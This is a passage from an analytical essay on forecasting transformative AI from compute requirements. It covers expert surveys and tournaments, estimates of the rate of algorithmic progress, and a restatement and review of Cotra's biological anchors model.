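A working year is only one possible target. A model that could reliably do a month of research by itself, about 170 hours, might change science a great deal if a laboratory ran a hundred thousand copies of it. At the four-month doubling time, a one-month horizon would take a little over one order of magnitude less effective compute than a one-year horizon, and a 40-year career would take nearly two orders more than a year. The choice of horizon makes a modest difference compared with the choice of passage length in the Direct Approach, where making the passage ten times longer adds about six orders of magnitude.

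The required success rate may matter as much as the length of the task. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. That is acceptable when somebody can easily check the result and try again, as with a program that has tests. When a year of research fails, much more work is lost, and it may take another year to find out that it failed.

Horizons might also stop growing exponentially. People divide a year of work into days and weeks, notice when something has gone wrong and change the plan. A model that learned to do this well might go from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon with very little extra compute, so the straight-line estimate would be far too high. The estimate would be too low if longer projects depend mainly on the kind of judgement that METR's newer tasks try to measure.

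## How to elicit and read expert judgement

Every estimate so far contains a number that somebody had to guess, such as Cotra's horizon length or the slowdown factor in the Direct Approach. Since the estimates rely on judgement anyway, it is worth collecting that judgement carefully and from more people.

One can ask an expert for the compute requirement, for an input to a model (such as the price of computation in 2030), or for the date when transformative AI will arrive. Most published answers are dates, probably because most AI researchers have an opinion about dates but few have thought about the requirement in FLOP. Unfortunately, a date is very hard to convert into an amount of compute.

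### How to ask for a compute requirement

A good forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, a rule that lets a third party decide later what the right answer was. "How much compute will the largest run in Epoch AI's database have used by the end of 2027?" has an answer anyone can look up. The compute requirement doesn't. Even after somebody builds a transformative system, it may stay unclear whether a tenth of the compute would have been enough. The best an organiser can do is fix the conditions, for example:

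*Suppose a developer had the algorithms of 2026, as much hardware as it wanted, suitable data, and several years to build training environments. What is the least training compute that would produce a system able to do essentially all the work of a research scientist that doesn't require hands?*

Respondents should answer in quantiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of log FLOP, because a single answer like "1e32" doesn't show whether they are sure to within one order of magnitude or ten. They should also give a separate probability that no amount of compute would be enough with those algorithms. Otherwise, a sceptic can only express that view by naming an absurdly large number.

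It helps to let experts practise first on questions with known answers and show them how they did. If someone's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten will contain the true answer. The chance that five or fewer out of ten do is about 0.2%, so that result is good reason to give the person's estimates less weight. Ten questions are too few to distinguish good forecasters from very good ones, and skill at forecasting next year's chip prices may not carry over to transformative AI. It also helps to ask experts for written reasons, because readers can then find mistakes they couldn't see from a number alone.

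The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that depends on a compute requirement of this kind. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in its original model the group used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder is a narrower target than transformative AI, and the compute requirement depends on both measured time horizons and a judgement about which horizon is long enough.

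### How the existing exercises measure up

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to the ideal procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions a year or so ahead. Participants argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants gave all five quantiles for several AI questions, but the organisers didn't ask them to estimate the compute requirement.

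The Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because the panel keeps the same members, the Institute can repeat a question and see whether people have changed their minds. If a survey draws a new sample each time, a shift in the median may only mean that different people answered.

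AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed new samples of machine learning researchers since 2016. The strengths of its surveys are their size and continuity. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions from 2016 and again sampled researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. These researchers know machine learning well, but AI Impacts chose them for their publications, and people who can design better networks aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

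### What the tournament's inputs imply

Several tournament questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Institute, took the superforecasters' median answers and put them into it:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
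| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that someone can afford the necessary compute by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Using the optimistic and pessimistic ends of their answers gives a range from 2065 to after 2100.

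Most of the difference between the superforecasters and Cotra comes from hardware and spending. Together, the price and spending trends imply that physical compute grows tenfold about every nine years on the superforecasters' numbers and every four on Cotra's. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question was about image classification, where she also expected faster progress than on something as broad as transformative AI.

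The Direct Approach's forecast shifts in the same way. Hadshar found that its median date moves from 2036 with Epoch AI's default inputs to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. The superforecasters' view of algorithmic progress is pessimistic relative to Epoch AI's default rate, which is faster than Cotra's.

Both exercises keep the original model's compute requirement fixed and change how quickly the world reaches it, so neither is evidence about the requirement itself. The superforecasters would probably have rejected that requirement too. In a survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their own inputs gives about 35%, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. They may have thought the requirement was much higher than Cotra did, or that compute wouldn't be enough by itself. The definition must also explain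 some of the gap, since the survey counted AI as transformative only if world output grew by more than 15% in a year. Without a question about the compute requirement, we can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

### What people answer when asked for a date

| Exercise | Asked | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 |
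| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | 2042 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | 32 to 34 | 2060 |
| Tournament, experts | October 2022 | 23 to 24 | 2046 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | 314 forecasters | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 8 forecasters | 2043 |
| Institute's panel, experts | April to May 2026 | panel members | 2050, if before 2100 |
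| Institute's panel, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | panel members | 2047, if before 2100 |

AI Impacts asks researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) responded. It then removed those it had invited by mistake. The median forecast has come 19 years closer since 2016, mostly between 2022 and 2023.

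Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and Samotsvety is a small team with a strong record in forecasting contests. Epoch AI cautions that Metaculus's good overall record is little evidence of its accuracy on AI decades ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus questions with specific capability thresholds has shrunk from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025.

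The Institute's panel gave dates of 2050 and 2047, which look late beside these, but they apply to a specific definition of artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median estimate of the chance of that was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

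To get an unconditional date, one has to put the other 20% back. The experts' conditional forecast has a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional median is around 2057. (This treats the medians of several answers as if one person had given them, which is only roughly right.)

### Turning a date back into compute

It is tempting to read a compute requirement out of these dates. If the median expert expects transformative AI in 2050, perhaps the requirement is whatever effective compute developers will have by then:

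log₁₀(requirement) = log₁₀(compute today) + orders of magnitude gained by the date

Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP in 2025. If effective compute grows tenfold every year from there, a date of 2050 implies a requirement of 5e51 FLOP. If it instead grows tenfold a year for only five years and then doubles every year, it reaches 5e31 FLOP in 2030, and twenty doublings multiply that by about a million. The same date then implies a requirement of 5e37 FLOP, which is 14 orders of magnitude lower.

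| Growth of effective compute after 2025 | Implied by a 2042 median | Implied by a 2050 median |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 5e43 | 5e51 |
| Tenfold for five years, then doubling yearly | 2e35 | 5e37 |
| Tenfold every 2.6 years (Cotra's early rate) | 2e33 | 2e36 |
| Tenfold every 3.4 years (superforecasters' inputs) | 6e31 | 1e34 |

All of these figures assume 2025 algorithms, because the calculation starts from a 2025 run. The top right figure is 50 billion times Cotra's estimate for the whole of animal evolution, and hardly anyone who answers "2050" can mean a requirement that large. They presumably expect growth to slow down, but the survey didn't record when or by how much. The result therefore depends mostly on the growth path the analyst chose. Experts who agree about the requirement might also give different dates. If two experts both think it is 1e35 FLOP, but one expects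 tenfold growth every year and the other every 2.6 years, they will answer 2033 and 2047. The survey results will then suggest that they disagree about AI, when they disagree only about growth.

An expert's date also doesn't have to depend on compute at all. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the researchers surveyed gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply, and 2098 for the point when every occupation could be automated. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two should need about the same training compute. But if effective compute doubled every year, it would grow by 17 orders of magnitude in the 56 years between the dates, so at least one of them is a poor guide to compute. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so big.

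Some respondents may think that no amount of compute would be enough with current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 66% thought human-level general AI already existed or would arrive within five years. But 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. If someone answers 2029 because they expect a breakthrough then, their date is a guess about when somebody will have an idea, and a growth curve for compute can't convert it into FLOP.

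A conditional question avoids most of this. An organiser could ask, "If a developer trained a system with 1e32 FLOP, using 2026 algorithms, how likely is it that the system would be transformative?" Asking the same about 1e29 and 1e35 gives three points on the cumulative distribution without requiring experts to predict a date. Experts' date forecasts can then serve as a check. The organiser can convert a bottom-up compute estimate into a date using a stated growth path, compare it with the experts' dates, and ask them about the difference.

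### What distorts the answers

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, as in the tournament's follow-up survey. According to Hadshar, this survey offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. About 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The median expert also gave a 16% chance of 15% annual growth by 2070 and a 10% chance of it by 2100, although the chance by the later date cannot be lower.

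Organisers also make mistakes with wording. In one early question, the Institute's panel members predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. These shares are easy to misread as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" and 30% "rapid" gives a majority for "rapid" no chance, but their answer can be misread as giving it a 30% chance. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about general AI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still partly measures what people expect their colleagues to believe.

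Forecasts of "AGI" depend on how it is defined. On the last day of the tournament, Metaculus's forecasters put a weaker version of AGI at 2028 and a stronger one at 2040. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up survey, which defined it as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much as that would, they gave 13% by 2070.

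Non-response is harder to assess because we don't know which way it biases the results. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2022 took part, and Epoch AI pointed out that people who expect AI soon may be more willing to answer. On the other hand, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest survey, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. They have seen unreleased models, and many of them expect faster progress. In the tournament, only five to nine AI specialists answered the questions about dates.

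The respondents have also read the same models. One tournament team supported a higher forecast by citing Cotra's shortened timeline, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey. It also quoted Karnofsky's probabilities, which drew on Cotra's model and on expert surveys, and on another question it thought "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to such people. Samotsvety's forecasts moved to earlier dates, and Epoch AI attributes much of that change to a move towards models based on trends in compute and algorithms. If forecasters are partly repeating the models, their agreement with the models adds rather little evidence. That would weaken the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because independent methods agree on it.

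Forecasters also react to the same news. The tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety, who both had good records, forecast when AI systems would pass a demanding conversation test. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and Samotsvety's was 2043. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the 17-year gap.

### How the nearer forecasts have turned out

No one can yet score a forecast for 2050, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. A few shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates.

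The tournament's hardware forecasts failed within months. By 2023 a dollar already bought more computation than the superforecasters' 90% interval allowed for 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run cost about $60 million, compared with the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million. The forecasters' written reasons explain some of these errors. Some started from old price data, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Others thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for years.

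Multiplying the superforecasters' two medians gives about 2.5e25 FLOP for the largest run of 2024, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Their spending trend puts the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would cost about $700 million at the superforecasters' price per FLOP and $130 million at Cotra's, so a developer may have passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure in 2025. Cotra overestimated, with inputs that imply a run of 3.8e27 FLOP in 2025, nearly eight times Grok 4's compute, but she was still closer than the superforecasters.

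More recent forecasts have also been too low. In spring 2026 the Institute's panel predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year, measured at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

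Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months would require doubling about every seven months, so the median expert may have extended METR's original trend instead of the faster recent one. The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. At a four-month doubling time, 3.1 hours becomes eight in less than six months.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws a similar conclusion from recent benchmark results, which suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster might correct for this by moving the dates earlier. For example, if everything takes four months where experts expect seven, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to about 14, and the median becomes 2040. This correction assumes that experts arrived at 2050 by extending benchmark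 trends. Many of them may instead think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing professionals, and one tournament team noted that the field has a history of about 75 years of optimistic predictions that overlooked the difficulties.

The forecasters who follow the trends most closely also keep revising their estimates. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of METR's new measurements. By November the group's feed listed an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (AI Futures Project, 2026). Because new measurements can help move a forecast by more than a year, an old survey median should be cited with its date, as a compute requirement should.

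## How to bring old estimates up to date and learn from past training runs

The compute estimates so far assume the algorithms of different years. Cotra's medians are for 2020, the Direct Approach uses a scaling law from 2022, and the extrapolations from METR's time horizons start from the models of 2026. To compare them, a forecaster picks a common year and divides each estimate by the algorithmic progress since its own base year:

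requirement in year t = requirement in base year / r^(t − base year)

Here r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Small differences in r compound quickly. Over six years, an r of 1.3 divides the requirement by about 5, an r of 3 by about 700, and an r of 6 by about 47,000. Published estimates of r range from about 1.6 to 60.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

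The simplest method is to fix a result and track the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months, so r was about 1.7. They expected similar rates only on tasks with comparable investment where people agreed that there had been a lot of progress.

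Language models are harder to compare in this way, because few people retrain old ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a statistical model to over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D:

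N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is the base year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes r about 3. The original 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or an r between 1.8 and 5.3, but a later calculation with updated data widened the range for r to between 1.5 and 64. The estimate covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning or anything else developers do to a model afterwards.

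Benchmarks capture some of those later gains, but they go out of date within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their model, the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks. According to the survey in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's main method gives an r of 6, with intervals from 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other methods in the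 same paper gave 10 and 20.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The median line gives an r of 16, and a weighted average gives nearly 60.

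The individual lines gave anything from 2 to 30,000, which is a good reason not to take either summary figure literally. In the discussion of Scher's post, a critic suspected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models reputed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and got 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still hold. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models use some of their compute at inference, which the training figures don't include. Scher expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

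### Why the rates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Catching up is easier than going first because, once a large model exists, developers can train a small one on its output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. But developers can't build the first transformative model this way, because they would have no transformative model to distil.

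Catch-up rates are therefore wrong for restating a compute requirement. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP would drop to about 6e23 by 2026, which is what DeepMind used in 2022 to train Chinchilla, a model that was not transformative.

Statistical estimates of progress at the frontier also have problems. The 2024 model by Anson Ho and colleagues assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have better algorithms, the model can't properly separate the effects of compute and algorithms. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho calls this objection potentially devastating and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

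Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 1e19 FLOP, better text had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. These factors multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and text together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying separately measured improvements can therefore exaggerate progress a good deal.

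Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the gain from better algorithms depends on the amount of compute used. The innovations they tested on small models together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with estimates for everything they couldn't test, the total was under 100, whereas the statistical model from 2024 implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They think most of the difference comes from gains that appear only at larger scales. When they compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

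Extending these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 3,360-fold total gain, or 2.1-fold a year. That is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. These trends also can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, and better data and post-training seem more likely causes of that improvement.

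Scale dependence also makes r depend on which old algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

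This matters for Cotra's estimates because their baseline is 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Of the 3,360-fold gain, a factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and should not be applied to a 2020 estimate. The rest is a factor of 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, and a factor of 2.6 from smaller improvements, some of which also predate 2020. Together these give a gain of at most about 10-fold by 2023, or roughly 2-fold a year. This excludes gains from better data and post-training, and the gain from Chinchilla's rule should be larger for larger training runs.

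| Estimate | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small controlled runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Hernandez and Brown | image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | benchmark scores, including some post-training | 6 |
| Scher | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

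Ho's guess for r, including post-training, is 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he warns that his guess could easily change. Much of the post-training progress is recent, so a forecaster who accepts his guess might use 3 for 2020 to 2023 and 10 for 2023 to 2026, which averages about 5.5 a year. An r of 3 seems a sensible central value for restating 2020 estimates, with 6 as a serious possibility. Readers who trust only controlled experiments might use about 1.5.

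Even a well-measured r is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists several things the concept leaves out. These include the effects of scale, the difference between repeating old results and reaching new ones, and the fact that some training computation has to happen in sequence, however many chips a developer owns.

### The restated estimates

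The table restates the main estimates for 2026 algorithms. The 1.3 column is close to the rate Cotra assumed.

| Estimate | Base year | As stated | r = 1.3 | r = 3 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2020 | 1e27 | 2e26 | 1e24 | 2e22 |
| Short-horizon network | 2020 | 1e31 | 2e30 | 1e28 | 2e26 |
| Genome | 2020 | 3e33 | 6e32 | 4e30 | 6e28 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2020 | 3e34 | 6e33 | 4e31 | 6e29 |
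| Long-horizon network | 2020 | 1e38 | 2e37 | 1e35 | 2e33 |
| Evolution | 2020 | 1e41 | 2e40 | 1e38 | 2e36 |
| Direct Approach, corrected constants | 2022 | 1e32 | 4e31 | 1e30 | 8e28 |

Adjusting the estimates to the same year's algorithms removes much of their apparent disagreement. The medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP is far above the 7e29 and 5e31 FLOP from extrapolating time horizons, but those two figures already assume 2026 algorithms. Updated to 2026 with an r of 3, the medium-horizon median becomes 4e31 FLOP, which is between the two.

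The same r is unlikely to suit every row. Ho and colleagues measured how fast the compute needed for a given loss falls, which is almost exactly what the Direct Approach needs. For the lifetime anchor, a large r lowers the requirement to 2e22 FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. If that were right, somebody would have trained a transformative model years ago. Cotra's limits on future progress guard against this. Epoch AI's interactive version of the Direct Approach instead starts from a rate measured in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (an r of 2.5), and multiplies it by an uncertain factor for how well that rate carries over to transformative models.

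### What unsuccessful runs rule out

Developers have already used more compute than some of the restated figures. Since no one has produced transformative AI, those figures are probably too low, and the probability assigned to them should move to higher amounts.

Cotra made this correction for 2020. She argued that if a run the size of AlphaStar's, or a few orders of magnitude larger, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one by then, or at least have had a massive economic impact by trying. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and companies would have paid far more for a likely profit. She therefore multiplied the probability at each amount of compute C by a weight:

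w = 0 below 1e23 FLOP; w = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 4 from 1e23 to 1e27; w = 1 above 1e27

At 1e25 FLOP, for example, the weight is one half. She then rescaled what was left so that it added up to 100%. The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and under 5% of any other's. An anchor that loses probability this way has made a partly wrong prediction, so Cotra also trusted it less. (She describes the update against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% is only a factor of 1.4.)

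To redo this today, we can convert a recent training run's compute into its equivalent with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP in 2025. At an r of 3, five years of algorithmic progress multiply that by 243, so the run was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in 2020. This is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's original median.

The upper end of the rule also needs updating. Cotra's 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion in 2020, at her optimistic price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. By 2025, $10 billion could buy roughly 14 to 76 times Grok 4's compute, depending on the price forecast. So the upper end should now be one or two orders of magnitude above the largest run, instead of four. Suppose it is two.

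Cotra's distributions aren't simple curves, but bell curves over log FLOP come close. One centred on 1e27 with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude loses about 30% under her original rule, and its median rises to about 2e28, near her own corrected figure of 1e28. For the short-horizon anchor, a standard deviation of 4.5 orders reproduces the 10% loss. Applying the new rule to these curves gives:

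| r | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Lifetime anchor loses | Short-horizon anchor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2e27 FLOP | 64% | 28% |
| 3 | 1e29 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 4e30 | 90% | 55% |

The lifetime anchor therefore loses most of its probability at any plausible rate of progress. The remaining part of the short-horizon anchor also shifts far upward. At an r of 3, its median becomes about 3e33 FLOP in 2020 terms, or 1e31 with 2025 algorithms. This matches the original 2020 figure because better algorithms lowered the requirement by more than two orders of magnitude over five years, while the lack of success in that time raised the estimate by about as much. Anyone who updates the anchors for better algorithms but not for the lack of success will get requirements that are far too low.

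The forecaster can restate or truncate first and get the same result, as long as both steps use the same r. In 2025 terms, the lower end of the rule is 5e26 FLOP, the physical size of the run. If someone has since completed an unpublished run of 3e27 FLOP, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, the lower end is already higher.

### How strong is the inference?

Cotra's argument applies to a run that didn't produce transformative AI only if the run meets several conditions, such as having used good algorithms for its year. If Grok 4, like Grok 3, used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, its effective compute was below 1e29.

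The developer must also have had the right data and training environments, which Cotra assumes in estimating the compute requirement. Developers have to build these, and in 2025 they were still spending heavily on new environments for reinforcement learning. A run can easily have enough compute and still fail because the model lacked the right data or environments. Such a failure would be a reason to expect transformative AI later, but it would be little evidence about the compute requirement.

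People may also not yet know everything existing models can do. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training methods are often equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the training compute, and that early reasoning models gained about a factor of ten on some benchmarks. Someone could apply such a method to a model trained last year. Strictly, this counts as algorithmic progress after the run, so it doesn't affect what was possible with 2025 algorithms. But it may take a while after a model is trained before anyone knows whether its training was enough.

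Slow deployment has a similar effect. Firms have had Grok 4 for little more than a year, so the absence of an economic transformation is weak evidence about what it could do if people deployed it widely. It is much stronger evidence about GPT-3, which has been around for six years. The strength of the evidence also depends on how transformative AI is defined. Growth of 15% a year has clearly not occurred, but people can argue about whether current systems can do "essentially all" the work of research, and they will argue more as systems get closer to that threshold.

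These objections mostly concern the last order of magnitude or two of compute. Developers have had years and dozens of attempts to exploit amounts well below what many of them have used, so the weight there should be very near zero. Near the size of the newest runs, a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 seems more reasonable than Cotra's zero. A cautious forecaster could start the slope an order of magnitude lower to allow for this.

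*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's review of February 2026, goes further. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor, which he calls the "seconds" anchor, is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the horizon of Cotra's training data with METR's task time horizon. Developers trained today's models largely to predict the next token, with data points of about a second, and the models can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, that is evidence for short training horizons. The case against the short-horizon anchor has to come from the compute already used, which rules out perhaps half of the anchor's probability distribution.

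### The record of the biological anchors forecast

Cotra's original forecast had a median in the early 2050s, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. Her later views are less clear. Epoch AI gives only a vague, second-hand account of her most recent estimate, "probably somewhere in the 2030s". In the title of a 2026 post, she said that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, so she has presumably not moved back towards 2050.

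In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. She had assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at a given rate. In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the research speeds up that progress, which leads to better AI that can do more of the research. A central quantity is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate the most demanding cognitive tasks to the amount needed to automate the easiest 20% of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected the world to cross this gap in about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

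In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander's review uses this comparison to explain what went wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they didn't account for developers training for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI found to be 3.0-fold. That input accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

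A rough calculation shows how much this matters. From GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP to the medium-horizon median of 3e34 is about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

| Growth of effective compute | Time to cover the distance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 21 years | 2041 |
| 5.5-fold (Cotra's rates, but with r = 3) | 15 years | 2035 or 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | 11 years | 2031 |

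The first row roughly reproduces Cotra's original median, but the second doesn't. The 3.6-fold figure therefore probably describes the early 2020s, when she expected spending to rise quickly, and the growth she assumed for later decades was even further below 10.7. Changing only r makes the date about 15 years earlier.

Cotra based her figure of 1.3 mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who had found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined benchmark but can't yet aim at a transformative task. She said she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her argument for the adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The adjustment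 explains a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and the rest comes from relying on image classification.

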